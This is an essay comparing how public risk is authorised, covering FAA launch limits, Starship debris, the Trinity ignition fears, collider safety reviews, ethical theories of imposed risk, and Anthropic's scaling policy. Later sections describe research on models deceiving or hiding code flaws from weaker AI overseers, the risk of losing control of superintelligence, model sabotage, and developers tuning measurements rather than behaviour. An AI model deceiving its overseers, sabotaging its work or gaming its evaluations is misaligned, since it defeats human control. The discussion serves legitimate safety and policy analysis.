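The total is just under the limit of 0.0001, but the company still can't launch. The expected number of casualties among the 20 people near the pad is 0.00004, so each faces a 2-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury, twice the individual limit. If the company moved them away for the day, the total would fall to 0.000053 and the launch would meet both limits. A real analysis works the same way but covers many more moments in the flight and many sizes of debris.

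An unreliable rocket can pass this test. If the area around the pad is empty, the rocket in the example could have a 50% chance of breaking up over the sea and still only just reach 0.0001, because so few people are at sea there.

Average casualties also don't show how many people a single accident could hurt. A 1-in-10-million chance of injuring 1,000 people produces the same expected casualties as a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring one. The FAA therefore has a separate rule for accidents that could hurt many people at once. To meet it, a company can equip the rocket to abort its flight, prove that the rocket is reliable enough, or show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. A break-up over the island would cause an average of 0.1 casualties, a hundred times that limit, so the company would probably need a way to end the flight before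 the rocket threatened the island.

### What passengers sign

An operator must give passengers written information about the risks before it takes their money. The rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Operator informing space flight participant of risk*, requires the operator to describe every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure passengers, give the safety record of the type of vehicle being used, and disclose that unknown hazards exist. A draft of the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* adds that the operator must tell passengers that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe.

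Passengers must also have a chance to ask questions before they sign and date a consent form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the form must name the specific vehicle and state that the passenger understands the risk and is on board voluntarily.

As in medical research, people can consent to risks that nobody could impose on them. Congress has largely barred the FAA from making rules for the passengers' own safety, and SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend the restriction through 2027. The U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* includes a section requiring passengers and the operator to waive injury claims against each other, while outsiders keep their right to claim.

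The disclosure about unknown hazards partly answers Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can consent to a danger nobody can describe. A passenger can at least agree to fly knowing that the list of hazards is incomplete. But she chose the trip, benefits from it and can avoid the risk by staying at home, unlike someone living under the flight path.

### Who pays for an accident

The FAA decides how much insurance each launch needs by estimating its maximum probable loss. For losses to outsiders, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility* defines this as the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance. If an accident costing $300 million has a one-in-five-million chance and one costing $2 billion has a one-in-50-million chance, the company must insure itself for $300 million, because the larger accident is too unlikely to count.

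The required cover for outsiders' claims can't exceed $500 million, or the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. Within that limit, the rules protect victims well, because the insurer still has to pay if the company broke its licence conditions, stopped paying premiums or went bankrupt.

Above the insured amount, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today. In the example, it could cover the remaining $1.7 billion of the larger accident. It doesn't cover losses caused by a company's wilful misconduct. The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, applies to a launch if the company submits a complete licence application by 30 September 2028.

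The government can keep this promise only if Congress provides the money. If a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, which Congress could reject. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (Ground Based Space Matters, 2018), written by a space lawyer, deliberately puts the word "indemnification" in quotation marks.

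Whether the required insurance is adequate also depends on how accurate the estimate used to set it is. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) notes that Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, have found the FAA's estimation method outdated at times.

As with the cap on nuclear operators' liability, the public may bear part of the cost of a large accident, but the company must arrange the first layer of compensation before launch. An AI developer could meet the same requirement, though both layers together would cover less than a thousandth of the cost of the $5 trillion disaster in the earlier liability example.

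### Starship over the Turks and Caicos Islands

On 16 January 2025, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on a seventh test flight, and it broke up. The news organisation ProPublica reported that people in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British overseas territory, found pieces on their beaches and roads, and that the debris damaged a car, among other things. Seven weeks later, the FAA let SpaceX launch again, and the next Starship exploded. GDN Online reported that debris again fell over the islands and that SpaceX staff and local authorities had to clean it up.

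Before the ninth flight, the British government wrote to the US State Department to ask that SpaceX change the rocket's path to protect British territories, according to *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval*. ProPublica reported that the government also requested more information about new safety measures and enough warning to tell residents about them.

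The FAA made SpaceX redo its safety analysis to include the earlier failures. It also extended the hazard area, which aircraft had to avoid, from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations*. The FAA said it was in close contact with Britain, the Turks and Caicos Islands and other governments in the region. SpaceX had to carry $500 million in liability insurance, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. The FAA then cleared the flight, and the enlarged hazard area still covered the Turks and Caicos Islands.

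Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office during the launches, later told ProPublica that the risk from the accidents "was within the acceptable limits of our regulations" (interview republished by ScheerPost, 2026). His claim is plausible because, as the example showed, a rocket can fail often and still meet the limit if it mostly fails over water. The casualty limits also don't count damaged cars.

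But two failures without an injury are very weak evidence that he was right. Even if the true risk had been 100 times the limit, SpaceX would have expected only one casualty in 100 flights. Outsiders would have to check the calculation itself, and they lack the data. A year after the January explosion, ProPublica reported that it was still unclear how close the wreckage had come to aircraft. SpaceX had given the government its estimates of where debris fell but didn't respond to ProPublica's request for them. The world's largest pilots' union had warned the FAA of a "high potential for debris striking an aircraft". The FAA replied that a catastrophe is extremely improbable because the agency limits the number of aircraft exposed.

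The FAA had authorised the risk to the islanders. Its limits make no exception for foreigners, so residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands formally had the same protection as Texans. Unlike Texans, though, they couldn't vote for the Congress that gave the FAA its power. The FAA has to consult the State Department about foreign policy, which gave Britain a way to object but no veto. The islanders don't elect members of the British Parliament either, so they had little control over the government that objected for them.

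Britain had accepted a more general arrangement in two treaties, from 1967 and 1972, which make a country that launches a rocket liable for damage the rocket causes to another country. Like Atlantic Cement, the launching country has to pay but doesn't need its neighbours' permission. No similar treaty makes a country liable when one of its AI companies releases a model that causes harm abroad.

### Where the limit came from

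The FAA based much of its early rulebook on safety standards at government launch sites. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, and another 30 each from toxic gas and blast. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2014) proposed a single limit for all three hazards, and in 2016 the FAA adopted one of 100 per million. This is slightly more than the old total of 90, but a rocket whose only danger is debris can now use the whole allowance, more than three times what it had before.

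The public had some say, because the FAA publishes proposed rules and must consider comments, but industry had much more. When the agency rewrote its launch rules in 2018 and 2019, it first convened a committee from the aviation and space industries. According to the Congressional Research Service, a trade association then complained that the proposal covered only about half of what the committee wanted, while a former congressman put the figure above 70%. The FAA also extended the comment period twice at industry's request. The agency has a legal duty to promote commercial launches as well as to protect people from them.

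This is still public authorisation, since an elected legislature created the system and an agency accountable to it set the limit publicly. It's weaker than the vote in Cambridge, where residents studied the danger themselves and the council could stop the work.

The limit also applies to each launch separately, so the total risk can grow without anyone deciding that it should. If each of the 217 American commercial launches in 2025 had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected number of casualties would have been about 0.02. The government now wants 10,000 launches a year by 2035 (Novelly, 2026, *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*), which could mean an average of one casualty a year even if every launch stayed within the limit. A person exposed to the maximum individual risk 100 times a year would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death or serious injury that year. The same problem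 would arise if a regulator judged each new AI model separately and allowed each one to add a small risk.

The Trump administration is simplifying the rules. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes proposals to change how companies show they have guarded against accidents with many casualties. For an uncontrolled return from orbit, for example, a company could skip one of the casualty calculations if it showed that its vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to hurt several people. That might be just as safe, since the overall limit would remain, but it shows that the method of proving compliance matters as well as the limit. In December, the FAA also proposed leaving launch company staff out of a debris assessment so that it covered only the general public.

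### Could a regulator set a number for AI?

A launch company knows roughly how rockets fail, can use physics to predict where debris will land, and can look up how many people live there. The FAA also requires the company's risk estimates to be at least as cautious as the evidence from past accidents and tests. An AI developer has no past catastrophes to compare with its estimate, and the danger from misuse depends on what other people choose to do.

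Suppose experts disagree about the chance that a new model will help someone kill 1,000 people, with estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. The expected number of deaths would range from one to 0.0001. The lowest figure would just meet the FAA's limit for a rocket launch, and the highest would be 10,000 times that limit. Even with a clear limit, whoever chose the estimate would decide whether the model met it.

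In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung advised companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability limits, and then to rely mainly on those limits when making decisions. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, for example that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The researchers thought this more principled than judging a model by its capabilities, but much harder to measure. They also thought regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds. The EU's later Code of Practice relies heavily on capability tiers.

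Other proposals rely more on numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first decide how much risk they will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity, and then turn that limit into measurable targets for their models and safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority, rather than developers, set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which a system must meet it. Statistical tests would check whether the system did. This separates a judgement about values from a technical measurement, as the FAA's rules do, and makes it clear who is responsible for each.

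Levy and Perl's method suits a car's automatic brakes better than a frontier model. It makes small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and estimates how often the system would then make a mistake. It deliberately leaves out malicious attacks. Even if a chatbot gave dangerous help in response to only one in 10,000 randomly varied requests, someone who could make 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The method also relies on an assumption about the distribution of the system's scores that, as they acknowledge, doesn't always hold.

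The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the estimates themselves. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that forecasters have neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory from which to calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in their view a government that restricts people's freedom on that basis can't properly justify the decision to those who disagree. Their argument has less force for AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks than for extinction, because those happen often enough for researchers to count them.

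A regulator could respond to this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the developer. The FAA does this with rockets. A company that can't produce a valid analysis can't launch, even if nobody has shown that its rocket is dangerous. A strict version of this rule for frontier models might block every release that could contribute to a catastrophe, including many that would have done no harm. Without such a rule, though, the developer gets the benefit of the doubt while third parties bear the risk.

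## The 1945 bomb test and particle colliders: scientists who accepted a risk for everyone

In July 1945, American physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. Some of them had earlier feared that such a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Half a century later, other physicists had to judge whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. Neither group had a set limit on the risk, like the one the FAA sets for rocket companies, and nobody could have insured against the accident. Both groups decided for themselves that the danger was small enough, and went ahead.

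### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. The bomb would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. At a small meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat more air, so the reaction might spread around the world.

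Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of its Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that both men thought more experiments were needed to rule out the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to continue with the bomb in the meantime because they feared that German scientists were building one too.

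Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. He found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known version of the argument in a 1946 report, a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is hard to know how much of the later argument anyone had checked before the test.

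A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat, and the three men applied this test to air. The heat would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing. Most of the loss would come from hot electrons giving off X-rays, which would carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. At each temperature, the three men divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it fell below one, the fire could spread.

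Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Their most pessimistic version assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, but a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the worrying temperatures, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the hot electrons would have lost more energy as light, which would have stopped the reaction.

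The report nevertheless ended with a request for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurements and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in the report, so the calculation had been properly cautious. But the experiments Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary took place years after the explosion.

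The scientists seem to have decided among themselves to accept the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he knew of no evidence that they had raised it with civilian leaders. If they didn't, the president's approval of the bomb programme could not have covered this risk, because he would not have known about it.

By the day of the test, the possibility had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe was certain it wouldn't. But when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

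### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That is an average, since either nobody would have died or everyone would have. Writers have changed the figure in retelling it. Horgan gives one in three million, or about 770 expected deaths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on keeping control of advanced AI, gives three in 100,000, or 69,000 expected deaths.

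Compton may never have set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, disagrees in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look reckless. But Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated the number, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

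Three in a million is therefore best read as one man's reported opinion of what would be tolerable, not as an estimate of the danger. At that level, each person would have faced three times the FAA's individual risk limit for a rocket launch, which doesn't sound outrageous. But the individual limit doesn't account for how many people could die at once. The expected number of deaths would have been about 70 million times the number of casualties that the FAA allows for the whole public.

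Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The race against the Nazis was nonetheless the main reason for taking any risk, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity. The project went on for other reasons, including the war with Japan. Many companies record accepted risks on a form with an expiry date. Such a form would at least have made someone ask whether the new reasons justified the risk.

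### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, a letter in *Scientific American* and an article in *The Sunday Times* raised the possibility that it would destroy the Earth.

Physicists focused mostly on the danger from strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary matter. If stable strangelets could exist, and the collider made one with a negative charge that survived long enough to meet ordinary matter, it might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Most physicists thought the first few steps were very unlikely.

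Wit Busza and three other physicists reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed it separately. Both groups gave theoretical reasons for thinking the collider safe and also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably have disappeared. The CERN group similarly argued that strangelets would have made stars explode more often than astronomers observe.

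This evidence can only show that the risk is below some value, called a bound, not that it is zero. The bound depends on how cautious the assumptions are. Kent multiplied the bounds by a world population of six billion.

| Review | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
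| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that people are usually averse to very large losses, so a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. He thought that clearly nobody would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been sure to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation.

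The true risk from RHIC could be far below the bound, and Kent accepted that it was zero if current theory was correct. But he thought that anyone who relied on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were as high as the bound.

The reviewers had also drawn conclusions that their numbers didn't support. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although that bound allowed for 600,000 expected deaths. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the true risk had equalled their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would have been about 63%.

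After Kent's criticism, Busza and his colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks and added that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, however, the US government had relied partly on the first version of their review when it allowed RHIC to start. If so, RHIC's public authorisation rested partly on assurances that the reviewers no longer gave. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to obtain permission again.

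Kent tried to derive a proper limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which accepted at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. By the same standard, the chance of killing six billion people should be no more than about one in a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) per year, a limit two million times stricter than CERN's main bound. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

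Some people involved in collider policy had discussed a much looser rule, the asteroid test. The chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity may be about one in a billion a year, and this rule would accept any artificial risk below that. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

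### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

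If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is, the chance of both is one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

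Weapons designers at Los Alamos made such a mistake in 1954. They predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield four to eight megatons, but they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

The safety case for RHIC had a flaw too. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that hadn't been. They corrected for this and still found the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

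A safety case is stronger if its arguments don't all depend on the same assumption. Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth, and Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in three stages. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would long ago have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

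Physicists published no odds of an LHC disaster, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small is almost useless as an estimate of the real risk, because an unnoticed error is so much more likely. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They thought nobody had justified such a figure.

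But they had no evidence for a higher figure either, and the result depends heavily on that figure. In their one-in-a-billion example, if a flawed argument leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, because most things with badly argued safety cases are safe anyway, the correction is too small to matter. Their argument shows that a tiny estimate is unreliable, but not that the risk is large.

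Critics have also said that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has proposed how it could, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster. For strangelets, physicists had described a mechanism that they could investigate.

They recommend that one team of experts try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each team criticise the other's work. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also argued for a devil's advocate. This would help with mistakes and wishful thinking, but it wouldn't give the public a say unless someone outside physics set the limit.

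In 2010, a US federal appeals court rejected a case brought by opponents of the LHC because a speculative fear of future harm didn't entitle them to sue. That left them no point at which they could sue, since the accident they feared would have killed everyone.

### Why driving is allowed

The simplest complaint against these scientists, that they didn't ask anyone's permission, also applies to drivers, each of whom slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. A ban on every risk without consent would rule out driving, flying and much of ordinary life. Philosophers call this the paralysis objection. Any theory of imposed risk has to explain why driving is acceptable, and the explanations lead to different verdicts on Trinity and the colliders.

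Expected-value reasoning means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the best total. By this reasoning, driving is acceptable because its benefits outweigh the deaths, and Trinity might have been acceptable even at Compton's limit. The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day on average, so shortening it by six hours would have justified the 7,000 expected deaths at that limit.

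That sum includes only people alive in 1945. Kent estimates that the Earth could support roughly 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, so a three-in-a-million chance of losing them means an expected loss of 300 billion lives. Whether the risk seems acceptable therefore depends on how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, which philosophers have not settled.

Robert Nozick began with individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to be harmed, it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of harming them violates it, and he doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw the line in a principled way. He would permit many risky actions, such as driving with insurance, as long as those responsible compensated anyone they injured. Society could prohibit actions that were too dangerous or too frightening, but it would have to compensate people the ban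 disadvantaged. For example, a person with epilepsy who wasn't allowed to drive might have a claim to help with taxi fares.

Compensation fails when a risk threatens everyone. The company responsible for an ordinary disaster may be insolvent, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave no company, no court and nobody to pay. The scientists could only have paid people in advance. At Viscusi's figure of $9 million for each expected death, CERN's main bound for RHIC implies a payment of 18 cents a person, or about $1 billion for the whole world. That would cover only the risk to each person's own life, not the loss of their children or of humanity's future, and people who didn't want the money would still have had to run the risk. Nozick's concern about fear wouldn't have protected people from a secret test either, because they couldn't fear a test they didn't know about.

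Contractualists ask whether an action could be justified to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small benefits to drivers can't simply add up to outweigh one pedestrian's death. Scanlon argues that driving can still be permissible because a ban on all risky behaviour would restrict everyone's life too much, so people can demand only reasonable precautions.

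James Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), and Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), give more weight to people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Frick argues that a vaccination programme can be justified to every child if it gives each of them the best prospects, even though doctors know it will fail to save a few. Driving is similarly acceptable because most people do better with roads than without them.

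This answers the paralysis objection, but it makes the colliders too easy to justify. CERN's main bound put each person's chance of death at no more than 2 in 100 million, which Kent compares with an American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack. Nobody has much of a complaint about a risk that small, and if complaints don't add up across people, it makes no difference whether the machine endangers one person or six billion. Frick allows that morality involves more than what individuals can reject, and a theory would need something else to explain why extinction is so bad.

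Sven Ove Hansson, who objected to giving everyone a veto over engineering projects, treats risk as something people exchange. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. RHIC is harder to defend because a farmer in Bangladesh shared whatever risk there was, but imposed no comparable risk on the physicists and could expect little benefit from their discoveries.

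Trinity fails Hansson's test badly. People in Hiroshima shared any risk of ignition equally with Americans, and three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on them. Of these theories, Hansson's best explains why the colliders and Trinity need more justification than driving does, but it leaves open how much each person must gain and who should decide whether the exchange is fair.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

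Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without permission. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, though the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers first.

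Häggström also sees a parallel between Trinity and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said at the time that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. The 1946 report on ignition ended similarly. The parallel isn't exact, because that report came after the test and stayed secret for decades, while OpenAI published its warning with the model. People could therefore object to GPT-4, though only once it was available.

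Like Hansson, Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's individual consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

A common objection to arguments about extinction is that they could forbid almost anything, because a bad enough outcome, however unlikely, outweighs any benefit. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

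In May 2025, Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI safety, called on companies to calculate the danger before releasing superintelligence. He named the probability of losing control of such a system the Compton constant. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that his calculations put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that if several companies calculated the constant together, the result would create political pressure for all of them to comply with safety standards.

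*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, offers a possible method for estimating the Compton constant. The researchers had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games that involved deception or hidden flaws in code, and measured how often the supervisor won. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, oversight succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. They say that repeating this in more realistic settings would give an estimate of the constant. They also warn that the chance of keeping control falls exponentially if people take the same gamble repeatedly.

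Tegmark's proposal would make companies state their assumptions, which others could then attack. But the ignition calculation compared two physical quantities, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts therefore applies to the Compton constant too. The flawed-calculation argument also applies, because it lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. If Tegmark's argument had an even chance of being wrong, and the true risk in that case were 5%, his 90% would fall to about 48%, which would still be a terrible risk. The constant's name is also a little misleading, since Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation.

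Even an accurate figure wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name the highest probability of extinction they would tolerate from AI, which he called their Faust parameter. His own was 2%, partly because advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

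The best reply on behalf of developers is that people would also die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a three-year delay would lead to about 180 million deaths, slightly more than the 160 million expected from a 2% risk of extinction. This assumes that AI would cure ageing and almost every disease, and, like the similar calculation for Trinity, it leaves out future generations. If AI prevented far fewer deaths, or a shorter delay removed most of the risk, waiting would save more lives than going ahead.

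People also stand to gain and lose very different amounts from the same risk. Someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a 2% risk of extinction for an early cure, while the parents of a healthy newborn could wait and have far more to lose. An average over the whole population hides that disagreement, and a developer that decides on its own when to release a model makes the choice for both of them.

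## Anthropic's rules for approving its own risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its procedure for deciding whether to accept catastrophic risks from its own technology. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023 and was the first frontier safety framework (a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Like the federal procedures for computer systems, it includes an assessment, a review and approval by named people. But none of them holds public office, and Anthropic can rewrite the rules.

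### Two people decide

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on any markedly more dangerous ones it uses only internally. The report must cover at least four dangers. The first two are that a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and that it could help expert teams invent new ones. The third is that it could sabotage an organisation that relies on it. The fourth is that it could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or leads to AI systems that nobody controls.

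Anthropic's specialists assess each danger and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also seeks comments from outside experts it trusts. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether any training or release that depends on it can go ahead.

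They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Neither body ordinarily votes on the report.

The two executives at Anthropic can approve a report over the objections of internal critics, whereas a NASA manager can't accept a safety risk if the technical authorities disagree. Those objections would be hard to hide, though, because the board and the trustees receive them and at least 200 employees can read the full report. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

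For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also had Claude review the section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers wouldn't approve of. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared one of his worries, that a company that knows how it will measure its models' behaviour may improve the measurements more than the behaviour.

### When two signatures aren't enough

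Marginal risk is what one developer's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. That decision probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls on interpreting the policy and is one of the two people whose power this rule limits.

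A risk report must get outside review if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with the report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review at any time.

| Situation | Who must approve | Outside review |
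|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Optional |
| Marginal risk plays a major role | The same two, the board and the Trust | Optional |
| Model past the automated-research threshold, and public report heavily redacted | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Compulsory |
| The Trust requests a review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Compulsory, but may stay private |
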